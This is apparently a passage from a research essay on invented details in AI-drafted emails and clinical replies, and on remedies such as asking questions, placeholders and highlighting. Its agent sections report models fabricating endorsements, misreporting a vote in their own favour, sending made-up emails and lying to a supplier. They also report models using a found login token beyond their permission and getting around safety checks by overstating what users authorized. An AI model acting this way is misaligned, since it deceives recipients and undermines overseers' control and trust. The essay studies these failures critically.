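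The 57% is not an error rate for Stanford's drafts, because the researchers deliberately took half of the sample from drafts that their error-detecting software had flagged. But it does allow a rough lower estimate. Even if all 50 flagged drafts contained errors, at least 7 of the 50 unflagged ones (14%) must have contained one as well. The basic version of the software flagged 22% of a larger sample, so the share of all drafts with an error would be at least

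$$0.22 + 0.78 \times 0.14 \approx 0.33.$$

This finding rests on one physician's judgment of a small sample, and many of the errors were omissions or unsuitable instructions rather than invented details. Still, a third is high enough that it matters how well the clinicians who send the replies catch the errors.

### Whether reviewers notice the mistakes

Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained wrong facts or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits corrected them.

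For each of the four flawed drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate.

With 20 physicians and four flawed drafts, the exact rate is uncertain, and other errors might well have been easier or harder to spot. The physicians had also never met these patients, whereas a family doctor might remember that someone is allergic to penicillin. On the other hand, the participants weren't under the time pressure of a full waiting room. More than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, so they also had several chances to become suspicious, which they wouldn't have if errors were rare. I would be surprised if the true rate in a busy clinic were close to zero.

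The Boston study by Chen and colleagues suggests that errors may get through because doctors keep much of a draft's content. Six radiation oncologists first answered simulated messages from cancer patients themselves, and then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words and the drafts 169. The edited replies averaged 160 words, and their content was much closer to the drafts than to what the doctors wrote unaided. With drafts, the doctors' agreement score for content also rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

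More agreement may be an improvement, since 0.10 is very low for six specialists. But it also means that the model's drafts partly determined what the patients would hear. When doctors start from a draft instead of a blank reply, they tend to look for errors in it rather than consider what the patient needs, so they can easily miss an omission.

The oncologists also judged that sending the draft unedited posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. These percentages don't measure how much risk remained after editing.

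Clinicians also protect patients by ignoring drafts, and better models may weaken that protection. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians start from 20 of every 100 drafts, that a quarter of those 20 contain an error, and that reviewers miss two thirds of the errors. Between three and four flawed replies then reach patients. Now suppose a better model makes errors in only a tenth of its drafts, and clinicians come to use 60 in every 100. With equally careful reviewers, four flawed replies get through. The drafts have improved a lot and the patients are no better off. (Doctors make mistakes in their own replies too, and a fair comparison would have to count those.)

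The Ohio State results give little reason to expect clinicians to use only the good drafts. On average, Lee and colleagues' two reviewers would have used at least part of about 53% of the drafts, but only 26% had no limitations. So even if they had chosen every flawless draft, about half of the drafts they chose must have had a flaw. They would have made major edits to many of these, which may have fixed some of the problems.

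### Answering shipowners from old cases

Outside medicine, the most detailed account comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships. Its technical help desk handles about 60,000 inquiries a year on ships in service. In *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts*, Bach, Babic and colleagues studied an experimental drafting feature that DNV introduced there in early 2024. When an expert clicks a button, the software searches 600,000 past cases for the three most similar to the new inquiry and gives them and DNV's original answers to GPT-3.5, which drafts a reply. The expert sees the draft with links to the three cases.

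The links are an advantage over the hospital systems, because the expert can open the old cases and see where a sentence came from. But the old cases are about other ships, so their details may not apply to the new one. Bach and colleagues print two inquiries about broken radars. In one, the owner had arranged a repair at the next port, and DNV replied that its surveyor could close the matter there. In the other, the replacement part wasn't available yet, and DNV proposed a temporary certificate valid for one month, with extra lookouts in busy waters and no need for prior approval from the ship's flag state. If a draft for a third ship copied the line about the flag state, the line could be wrong for that ship even though it came from a genuine DNV reply. A support checker that counted the old replies as sources might well approve it.

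The experts described themselves as skeptical but curious, and the drafts often needed manual changes to be accurate and relevant. In May and June 2024, the researchers could match drafts with final replies in 7,061 cases. About two thirds of these (4,647) had more than one draft. People don't usually ask for a second draft if they are satisfied with the first, though some experts were probably just trying out a new button.

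In the 2,306 usable cases with a single draft, Bach and colleagues found moderate similarity between the draft and the reply, measured using numerical representations of meaning and GPT-4o as a judge. They treat similarity as a rough guide to usefulness and acknowledge that a draft can be a helpful starting point for a very different reply. Similarity scores, like counts of shared words, are poorly suited to finding invented details, because a wrong date or port barely changes the score.

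### What the logs can't show

A log records whether someone clicked on the draft, how long the reply took and which words changed, but not why they changed. If a doctor deletes "no results are available at this time", the sentence may have been false, or true but unhelpful, or the doctor may have wanted a shorter message. If the doctor keeps a sentence, they may have checked it, known it to be true or never read it, so an unnoticed error looks the same in the log as a correct statement.

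Counting clicks has its own problems. Stanford's definition counts a draft as used if a clinician starts from it and then deletes all of it, but not if the clinician reads it, opens a blank reply and repeats its mistake.

To count the errors that reviewers miss, someone else has to know where they are. Biro and colleagues knew which drafts were flawed before the physicians saw them. A hospital could also have a second clinician compare a random sample of sent replies with the record, or check the chart a week later to see whether anyone had added the vaccine. This would be slow but feasible, and it would directly measure whether promises were kept. No such audit appears among the deployments described here.

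The low rates of use for hospital drafts probably don't carry over to ordinary email. Hospital drafts appear whether or not the clinician wants one, but someone who clicks "Help me write" in Gmail has asked for a draft and will presumably use it more often than 12% or 20% of the time. Fewer errors would then be discarded with unused drafts.

People who review drafts of ordinary work email may miss errors more or less often than the physicians in the simulation did. A sender knows why they can't make Thursday, so an invented client call should be easier to spot than a wrong dose, which a doctor may have to look up. But the sender may not remember when they last spoke to Dana or how long the meeting is supposed to last. Like the physicians, they would then need to look the detail up, but there may be no record of it. Senders also have less reason to be careful, because a wrong meeting length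 rarely hurts anyone.

Commitments are probably the part of the hospital evidence that applies best to other workplaces. Readers don't need medical training to recognize "I'll make sure to add that information to your chart" as a promise, and office email contains many similar promises, such as "I'll send the figures tomorrow." The San Diego physician caught the promise about the chart, but no one has measured how often doctors or office workers catch such promises.

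## Agents that write and send email themselves

Suppose an agent handles the message to Dana by itself. It writes that a client call has come up, proposes Tuesday at 2 pm and sends the email without showing the user a draft. In the hospital systems, a clinician at least had the chance to catch an invented detail. Here Dana is the first person to read the email, and she can't tell that the user never mentioned a client.

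An invented detail can also persist after the email is sent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent usually keeps notes, which become part of its prompt in later sessions. If the notes now include the invented "client call on Thursday", the agent may mention the call to someone else next week. A support checker that compared this second email with the notes would approve it, because the call is in the notes.

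The AI Village is a long-running public experiment that gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account from November 2025, covers two weeks in which four agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or invented details. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

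### From a refusal to a worldwide deployment

One of the agents' goals was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and all four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote back, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

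Opus 4.1 interpreted its reply correctly. Heifer's reply said only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection process was complex. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had engaged with the message and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool." It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of something.

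The claim then spread through the emails to other organizations.

| Agent | Claim about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | It finds the tool "valuable" |
| Sonnet 4.5 | It tested how fast the tool loads |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Its senior director tested the tool |
| Haiku 4.5 | It has fully adopted the tool |
| Sonnet 3.7 | It sees potential for addiction recovery programs |
| Opus 4.1 | It has validated the tool and is "deploying globally" |

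The loading test was real, but another agent, OpenAI's o3, had run it. Haiku 4.5 also made up one or two other charities that it said were about to start using the tool. Tekofsky doesn't date every email, so the rows are not in strict chronological order, but Opus 4.1's claims did grow over time. It first mixed the refusal with the "social proof", and tens of emails later it was claiming the worldwide deployment.

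The word "validated" probably contributed a lot to the error. It can mean that somebody checked something or approved it, and an agent that reads only the summary can't tell that neither happened. Repetition may have made the error worse, because when several agents state the same claim in a shared chat, several sources seem to confirm it, even though every version goes back to one misreading of one refusal.

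Opus 4.1's case is harder to explain, because it had the information it needed to reject the claim. Its notes, included in every prompt, contained both Sonnet 4.5's "social proof" and its own record of the refusal. Tekofsky suggests that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A simpler possibility is that the model used the note that suited a promotional email, which usually names a satisfied customer, and not the other. That would fit the explanation from pretraining, but nobody has tested it here.

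### Inventions with no misreading behind them

The same thing happened in the agents' next campaign, but without a starting point like the bad message from Sonnet 4.5 that could be blamed for the Heifer story. Their goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. They built a copy of Connections, a word game published by the New York Times, and wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts about it.

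From the start, Sonnet 4.5 claimed to have followed the gaming channel Wanderbots "for years", although the model had been public for less than two months. Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it as a warm-up activity. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from people who didn't exist and figures for how many people were playing.

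The only reasoning Tekofsky found behind those figures was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This describes what a promotional email normally contains at that point. It doesn't mention where the numbers would come from, or that there were none.

Apart from Sonnet 4.5, the agents started out accurately and began to depart from the facts after about five to ten emails. Saved notes could produce this pattern even if the agents never became less careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each email has a 10% chance of introducing an invention, and that the notes then carry the invention into every later email. The chance that the $n$th email contains at least one is

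$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 52% for the 7th email and 96% for the 30th. Over 30 emails, about 71% would contain an invention, compared with 10% if the agent began each email with clean notes. Other explanations are possible. The agents may have tried harder to impress people as their messages went unanswered, and Tekofsky doesn't report a repeat of the campaign with the notes wiped.

### Seven truthful emails

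Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails during the same period, and all of them were truthful. Tekofsky suggests that it may be the most reliable model in the Village, at least in what it writes about the world. (It also blamed the software for its own trouble with pressing buttons.)

Seven emails are too few to establish this. In the illustration above, an agent would send its first seven emails without inventing anything about 48% of the time, because $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. Gemini may have stopped before it made something up. But GPT-5 also sent only seven emails, and they contained made-up endorsements and the false story about Heifer.

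The case also can't show how often ordinary email assistants make errors. Only six agents sent anything, and because they shared a chat, their mistakes were not independent. Their goals rewarded promotion, and promotional emails tend to boast about users and endorsements in a way that routine emails, such as a request to move a meeting, do not. There was no comparison group, such as agents with the same goals and a person reading each email. Tekofsky chose the examples partly because they were funny, and the companies have since replaced all six models. The case does establish that a false claim can grow in this way without anyone asking for it.

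### Placeholders that look like facts

OpenAI's o3 sent no outreach emails, but when it couldn't find a piece of information, it made up a substitute and carried on, which would cause trouble in any email. It proposed an invented name and password when it got stuck creating a Twitter account, and it invented a person called Alex Doe when it had to build a personal website.

The stand-ins that o3 produced were unusually plausible, unlike a placeholder such as [date], so only a label in its notes distinguished them from real data. That label can be lost as the software condenses an agent's notes over time. For example, an agent might note "Dana, Tuesday 2 pm (made up, confirm with user)". If a later summary keeps only "Dana, Tuesday 2 pm", nothing shows that the user never chose the time.

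Tekofsky looked for cases where an agent invented placeholder data and later treated it as real, and found many from o3. None of the Village's other agents did this habitually, but Anthropic saw similar behavior while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The model entered placeholder data into what appeared to be live systems, and in at least a few cases it made up missing input data and proceeded as if somebody had provided it.

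### Mistakes or lies

Tekofsky does not call the agents' statements lies, because nobody knows what the models intended. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, and its staff had not noticed any case where an agent wrote in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so. They did find many false statements that suited the agent's purposes and that it should have known were wrong. When the agents held a public vote on whether o3 should stay in charge of an event, o3 reported a result in its own favor without checking, although nine of the 13 votes were against it.

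The absence of a written intention is fairly weak evidence, since a model's reasoning may leave out things that affect its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5 described an image in detail when the conversation contained only a placeholder for one. The answer showed no sign of doubt, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions repeatedly indicated that the model was fabricating. Anthropic warns that this tool can hallucinate too, so the finding is suggestive at best.

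The same report describes something much closer to a deliberate lie. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and warned it that it would be shut down if it failed to maximize profits. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was offering lower prices. It invented this as a negotiating tactic, whereas the client call in the message to Dana fills a gap. Giving an agent more information may prevent that kind of guessing but won't necessarily stop it from bluffing.

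### A real address at Christmas

Most of the people the agents wrote to had not received the emails because the addresses were invented, but later emails did arrive. On Christmas Day 2025, Sage, the non-profit behind the AI Village, gave its agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent found his real address in the public record of a code change.

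The agent completed the email over four short sessions, using its notes to pick up where it had left off. It had noted that the recipient and subject were in place, that it had not yet verified the text on screen, and that the Sent folder still held 58 emails. After sending the message, it confirmed that the folder held 59. So an agent can check carefully whether an email has gone out. Rereading Heifer's reply would have been just as easy, but apparently none of the agents did so before repeating the claim.

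The email to Pike praises publicly documented achievements, and Willison doesn't identify any invented facts in it. He objects to the project letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, and he thinks its focus on the agents' mistakes misses the point. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the agents now had instructions not to send unsolicited email, and that the project should probably have made this change when the agents first began writing to charities.

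An agent can send an accurate email that no person decided to send.

### Forwarding an email that doesn't exist

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a more direct test of what an agent does when it lacks the information or permission for an email. The model operated a computer through its normal screen interface, and the researchers had altered the computer to make each task impossible to complete as intended. One task was to forward an email that wasn't in the user's inbox. Sometimes Opus 4.6 wrote the email itself, based on hallucinated information, and sent it.

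Unlike the message to Dana, which had a real request behind its invented details, this email is entirely invented, and a recipient would naturally assume that the original existed. The correct response, as Anthropic explained in April, is to tell the user that the email is missing and ask what to do.

Opus 4.6 often used workarounds to get past the impossible tasks, even when its standing instructions discouraged them. Anthropic doesn't specify which instructions applied when the model sent the made-up email. It also counts all workarounds together, including cases where the model created a missing software project to finish a task, so the rate for made-up emails alone is unknown. The rate should be much lower in everyday use, because the email a user wants to forward normally exists.

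Anthropic separately reports rare instances of Opus 4.6 sending unauthorized emails to complete a task. In a related incident, a member of Anthropic's own staff was using the model when it needed to search an internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a login token for the messaging service Slack and used it to post in a public channel from the user's account. The user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but presumably did not expect it to post in public.

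### Whether newer models do this less

Later in February, Anthropic gave the same test to Claude Sonnet 4.6. By default, this model used workarounds more often than Opus 4.6, and it too occasionally wrote and sent the missing email. But instructions against this behavior worked better on Sonnet 4.6 than on Opus 4.6.

In April, Anthropic ran an updated version of the test and found a much lower rate for Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, an unofficial web summary of the results, gives the share of tasks in which each model used a workaround.

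| Standing instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage workarounds | 39.6% | 40.0% | 24.6% |
| Neutral | 34.5% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Discourage workarounds | 20.6% | 31.6% | 3.8% |

With neutral instructions, Mythos Preview used workarounds a little over half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 used more workarounds when its instructions discouraged them than when the instructions were neutral. This odd result may be chance, but it gives no sign that discouraging them helped.

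The improvement then partly reversed. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used workarounds slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, whatever its instructions. It also did worse on 500 prompts where the right answer was to ask for something missing. Each prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation that never took place.

| Model | Did not invent the missing item |
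|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 94% |
| Opus 4.7 | 92% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |

Mythos 5 therefore failed on 18% of these prompts, three times as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. This helped it answer more knowledge questions correctly, but it also made the model invent more when it lacked context. Kalai and colleagues describe the same trade-off for right-or-wrong marking, and it suggests that a more capable model won't automatically be safer to leave in charge of a mailbox.

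Two later reports are more encouraging but less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from the end of June, reports that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and is less prone to risky behavior on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. However, it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to state something it knows to be false if it judges the claim to be fairly harmless, which might well include a white lie about a client call.

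The behavior seems to have declined since early 2026, though not steadily. The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, mostly in artificial situations.

While monitoring real work inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety software or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This and similar behavior appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The equivalent in an email agent would be a false claim that the user had already approved the message.

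## Tests of ways to prevent or catch invented details

When writing software lacks a detail, such as how long a meeting lasts, it can ask the writer, look it up, leave it out, or let the model guess and rely on the writer to catch any mistake. Researchers have tried versions of all these approaches, but they have mostly measured speed, workload and general quality, and few have counted invented details.

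### Asking the writer first

Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, tested ResQ, a tool that asks the user questions before drafting a reply. GPT-4o reads the incoming email and writes the fewest multiple-choice questions that cover everything the sender wants to know. Each question quotes the part of the email it comes from. When an employer asks someone to join its fixed asset committee, for example, ResQ might ask whether they are willing and whether they can handle the annual inventory check. The user picks answers or adds new ones, and GPT-4o writes a reply from them.

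This works well for commitments, because the user decides before the model writes anything. If the sender asks which days in July are possible, the user ticks the days and the model doesn't have to make them up. Reasons are harder to cover, because someone inviting the user onto a committee doesn't ask why they might refuse. The questions may not cover this either, so the model could still add a reason to the refusal. ResQ also needs an incoming email, and the message to Dana may not be a reply to one.

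In a controlled experiment, 12 Japanese participants answered six emails with ResQ, six with an ordinary prompt box and six without AI. ResQ reduced their mental workload compared with both alternatives. It also made them more efficient, but Miura and colleagues defined efficiency as the number of characters in the final email per second, which rewards wordy drafts. This measure can overstate the time saved. In the phone study in *Content-Driven Local Response*, full AI drafts raised output from 2.05 to 7.21 characters per second, but the average time per reply fell only from 3.20 to 2.03 minutes.

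Eighteen other people rated how well the replies met the sender's requests. Replies written with ResQ scored 5.88 out of 7, those written with the prompt box 5.68 and those written unaided 5.19. The participants had received schedules and other background for each scenario, so Miura and colleagues could have counted details that this background didn't support, but they report no such count. Nobody yet knows whether ResQ reduces invented details, though its design gives good reason to expect fewer invented commitments.

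Eight people also used ResQ with their own Gmail accounts for five days. The researchers could not read these emails for privacy reasons, so they relied on interviews. Three participants felt less in control of what they wrote. One of them had trouble remembering her exchanges and sometimes did not know how to answer when her professor asked about an issue they had discussed. Senders who choose a commitment themselves by ticking a box may still forget that they made it.

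### Whether models ask the right questions

For a new message, the questions have to come from the user's rough text and some idea of what the finished document needs. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, tested this on legal documents with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper appeared online in October 2026 but comes from a 2025 workshop. The researchers wrote 15 flawed texts: five letters to a landlord, five sale agreements and five employment contracts. Given each text and a list of requirements, the model generated questions about whatever was missing. The researchers answered them, and the model wrote the finished document.

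The questions covered every missing item in 14 of the 15 cases, and Lauritsen and Westermann found no hallucinations in any of the documents. But they counted only entirely new facts as hallucinations and allowed the model to elaborate on facts it had. One tenant wrote that a leak ruined their computer. The finished letter called the computer "essential" for the tenant's personal and professional activities and mentioned financial loss and significant inconvenience. Some of that is a fair inference, but the tenant never mentioned using the computer for work, and a landlord could dispute that claim.

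Their printed sale agreement contains a less obvious example. The seller wrote only that the buyer would collect the car on December 20. The model asked about the car, the price, the seller's name and liability for defects, but not about the date of sale. It then dated both the sale and the contract December 20. Lauritsen and Westermann mention one case, presumably this one, in which the model did not allow for a sale and a delivery happening on different days, but they still count the document as free of hallucinations. The date of sale fails a stricter standard that rules out any unsupported detail.

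Even on the lenient count, 15 clean documents are too few to show that inventions are rare. If 18% of documents contained an invention, a sample of 15 would still be clean about 5% of the time, because $0.82^{15} \approx 0.05$. The researchers also answered every question fully, which busy people may not do.

A larger test with newer models suggests that they are good at detecting that information is missing but bad at judging how much. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, each with some information missing. For most of these problems, they could calculate exactly what a model needed to ask. They call a set of unknown facts sufficient if learning them would settle the answer, whatever the facts turned out to be, and define $k$ as the size of the smallest sufficient set.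 In their example, a swimming animal could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking about gills, eggs and feathers always identifies the animal, but no two questions are guaranteed to do so, so $k = 3$.

The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many to look for helped only a little. They could solve these problems when given all the missing values, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask.

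A bad first question did little harm if the model then asked a useful one. Twelve of 14 models did less than five percentage points worse when only their second question was useful than when their first was. Models also tended to learn more from the same number of questions when they could spread them over several turns. ResQ asks all its questions at once, which is quicker for the user but gives the model no chance to follow up.

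The results apply to email only loosely, because these problems have one right answer and an email doesn't. If the message to Dana only asks "Could we move it?", it needs no further facts, so $k$ is zero. A draft that gives a reason, a duration and a new time needs at least three. An assistant solving one of these problems has to ask for the missing facts, but one writing an email can also leave out the details that depend on them.

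### Blanks and instructions

A placeholder is a question inside the draft. "Could we move it to [day and time]?" shows the sender exactly which decision is outstanding, and nobody has to answer anything before seeing the email. A blank that slips through is embarrassing, but it doesn't mislead Dana, and an email program could refuse to send a message that still contained one. (An invented Tuesday gives the program nothing to look for.)

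*CoWriter* (2026), a system for writing documents together with a model, includes something similar. It instructs the model to check whether the source material supports each section of an outline, and to mark specific gaps with [TBD]. This should work for dates, prices and names, because it is obvious when they are missing. It is less likely to help with "catch-up", because the model has to detect that it has no information about the kind of meeting, and the word fits so well that nothing seems to be missing.

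Lauritsen and Westermann came close to testing placeholders when they had a model draft employment contracts. The model received a template with marked slots for items such as the company's name and the job title, and had to leave the rest of the wording alone. It asked for the right information in all five cases, but only one finished contract followed the template. The model also asked about details that had no slot, such as the start date, and then changed the fixed text to fit the answers. Ordinary mail-merge software would leave the fixed text alone, so for messages with standard wording, it seems safer to let the model ask the questions and have conventional software insert the answers.

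Developers can also tell the model not to add facts. The polished peer reviews described earlier contained fewer additions when the prompt had several safeguards, including an instruction to preserve the content, but the experiment couldn't isolate that instruction's effect. Lauritsen and Westermann similarly told their model not to ask for anything beyond the stated requirements, but it repeatedly did.

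The wording of the other instructions matters too. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps organizers correspond with seminar speakers, prompts its model to keep the email concise if the user hasn't given any details. This is sensible because a shorter email has less room for invention. But the same prompt requires explicit dates and forbids phrases like "next Thursday", which is good advice when the model has the dates but could lead it to invent one when it doesn't.

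### Replying one sentence at a time

*Content-Driven Local Response* tries to prevent unwanted content by having the user make each decision in turn. The user reads the incoming email on a phone, taps a sentence that needs an answer, and types a response or picks one of six suggestions. Two suggestions accept, two decline and two are neutral. Smart Reply similarly forced a refusal into its three suggested answers. A second screen joins the responses into an email, which the user can polish by pressing an "improve" button.

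The researchers compared this with full AI drafts and with typing by hand. Each of the 126 participants answered nine emails, three by each method. Every email came with a briefing that contained facts for the reply, such as the participant being unavailable on the date of a school reunion. The model, Llama 3 8B, didn't receive the briefing, so these facts were private, like the sender's reason for missing Thursday.

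| Method | Average time per reply | Replies that missed a key fact |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by hand | 3.20 minutes | 13% |
| Full AI draft | 2.03 minutes | 18% |
| Sentence by sentence | 2.95 minutes | 23% |

The method that was meant to keep people in charge of the content did worst, and the differences from both other methods were statistically significant. A likely reason, based on the logs, is that many people accepted a plausible answer instead of working out how to say what the briefing required. When people replied to a sentence they had tapped, they accepted a suggestion 83% of the time. Of the accepted suggestions, 80% had appeared without the user typing anything, and people left 92% of them unedited.

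How much people typed made a larger difference than which screen they used. Across the two AI methods, the AI wrote 83 replies from the incoming email alone, and 49% of these missed a key fact. The participants were paid to answer emails that weren't their own, so they had little reason to be careful. People answering their own email would probably do better.

A missing fact can easily lead to an invented one. Someone who forgets to mention that they are busy and taps a suggested reply that accepts the invitation has promised to come. The researchers judged that most of the replies that ignored the briefing would have been believable, so a recipient would have no reason to question them.

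Sentence-by-sentence replies did help with a different problem, the difficulty of including specific information, such as that a price of $200 was acceptable. About half of the complaints about full drafts concerned this difficulty, but people rarely complained of it when they answered one sentence at a time. The method seems useful for writers who know what they want to say, but it can't make other writers provide the details.

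The "improve" button also marks its changes in the text, like tracked changes in a word processor. When a model rewrites an email, software can find every added word exactly by comparing the two versions, so it doesn't need a support checker. If LaMPost had marked its changes this way, the patio would have stood out. But participants accepted an improved version of 274 of the 287 emails they tried the button on, and the log doesn't show whether they did so because the changes were good or because they hadn't read them.

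### Giving the model the mailbox and the calendar

An assistant with access to the sender's records can look up some of what it would otherwise guess. Typically, software searches the mailbox and calendar for entries that match the request, copies the best matches into the prompt, and has the model write the email. For an email from a seminar organizer to a speaker, *DoubleAgents* supplies their past correspondence, the seminar details, examples of the organizer's earlier invitations, and a record of how the organizer edited previous drafts.

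This is the best remedy for invented durations, dates and shared history, as long as somebody wrote the real details down. It can't supply a reason that the sender has told nobody, and although it can inform a commitment, the sender still has to decide whether to make it.

Retrieval can also replace a guess with a wrong fact. Suppose Dana and the sender agreed by phone to cut Thursday's meeting from an hour to half an hour, and neither updated the calendar. An assistant that looks up the meeting will write "our one-hour meeting", while one that guesses the length may well be right. Or suppose the sender knows two people called Dana, and the search finds last month's conversation with the wrong one. A support checker would miss both errors, because each statement has a source.

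Personal records can cause errors even in answers that have nothing to do with the user. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 1,000 questions for 500 simulated users. Half of the questions need the user's history, and half are about facts that are the same for everybody. The test counts an error as caused by personalization if the model answers correctly without the history and wrongly with it. On the factual questions, three small open models did worse as the researchers added more of the user's history to the prompt.

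Their fix works on the numbers inside the model that represent the text it is processing. Let $h$ be these numbers at a chosen layer when the model sees only the question. Adding the user's history shifts them by an amount $v$, giving $h' = h + v$. A small classifier, trained on examples where history helped and examples where it hurt, reads $h'$ and estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that the history is distorting the answer. The program then replaces $h'$ with

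$$\tilde{h} = \begin{cases} h' - v & \text{if } \hat{p} \ge \tau, \\ h' + \gamma(\hat{p} - 0.5)\,s & \text{if } \hat{p} < \tau. \end{cases}$$

Above the threshold $\tau$, this removes the effect of the history completely. Below it, the program makes a gentler adjustment of strength $\gamma$. The direction $s$ runs from the model's average state on questions that need the history to its average state on factual ones, so the adjustment can either strengthen or weaken the history's influence.

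The results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved history show why Sun and colleagues combined the two rules.

| Version | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| History, no fix | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Complete removal only | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Gentle adjustment only | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 34.8% |

The combined version recovers nearly all of the factual accuracy and loses less than one percentage point on personal questions. The 8.8% applies to this set of questions and is weak evidence of how often personalization misleads an ordinary assistant. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a model from another developer couldn't use it.

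It would also help less with email than these figures suggest. Removing the history works here because the model can often answer correctly without it. A model's general knowledge doesn't include the length of a meeting with Dana, so an email assistant that discarded a misleading record would have to guess. A mailbox may also make the guesses more convincing. If the sender's past emails are full of client calls, the model becomes even more likely to write "a client call has come up", and Dana has even less reason to doubt it. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to generate the same emails with and without the sender's old excuses in the prompt.

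### Getting the writer to check

If an invented detail reaches the draft, the writer has to catch it, but the physicians in the earlier simulation missed two thirds of the errors. One proposal is to make people think before they see the model's text. Ashktorab, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Text Generation*, tested this with 11 employees of a multinational company, who answered questions about personnel policy using a reference document. Each employee completed eight tasks, 88 in total. The AI's suggested answer was wrong in half of the tasks. In half of the tasks, employees had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then submit either one or a mixture.

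When the suggestion was wrong, answers scored 4.81 out of 6 if people had first written their own and 3.91 if they hadn't. That is a useful gain, but with so few participants it could be chance ($p = 0.09$), and Ashktorab and colleagues don't claim that the method works. When the suggestion was correct, writing first didn't improve the answers.

How people used the wrong suggestions is more informative than the scores. In one task, the AI incorrectly wrote that employees could use the company credit card to book a hotel for a private trip. Some participants copied this sentence and left it in when they added the correct rule, which is to use a personal card. A sender could make the same mistake by adding "I have a hospital appointment" to the message to Dana without deleting the client call.

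Some participants disliked the extra work, and one said that editing is always easier than starting from scratch. The objection is stronger for email, because someone who writes their own version of a two-line message before seeing the draft has already written the email.

Highlighting takes less effort from the writer, but its effect depends on which words the software highlights. *HoT* (2025) marks the facts in an answer that come from the question, so that readers can match them to the question. In a test with 63 students, who each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems, the marks made checking faster but also tended to make people believe an answer was right, even when it was wrong. In the message to Dana, such marks would fall on "can't make" and "Thursday", and could make the whole email look verified.

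Marking the unsupported words avoids this if the software can find them. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a language model with a suitable prompt found, at least in part, 7,542 of the 10,066 passages (74.9%) that people had marked as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Excluding those would raise the detection rate to about 89%, but GPT-5.4 didn't review the matches, which may also contain annotation mistakes.

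Counting a passage as found when the detector marks part of it is also a lenient standard for highlighting. When the detector marked too much, it included an average of 23 extra words. The message to Dana is only about 40 words long, so that many extra words would cover more than half of it, and the sender would have little help in finding the phrase to check.
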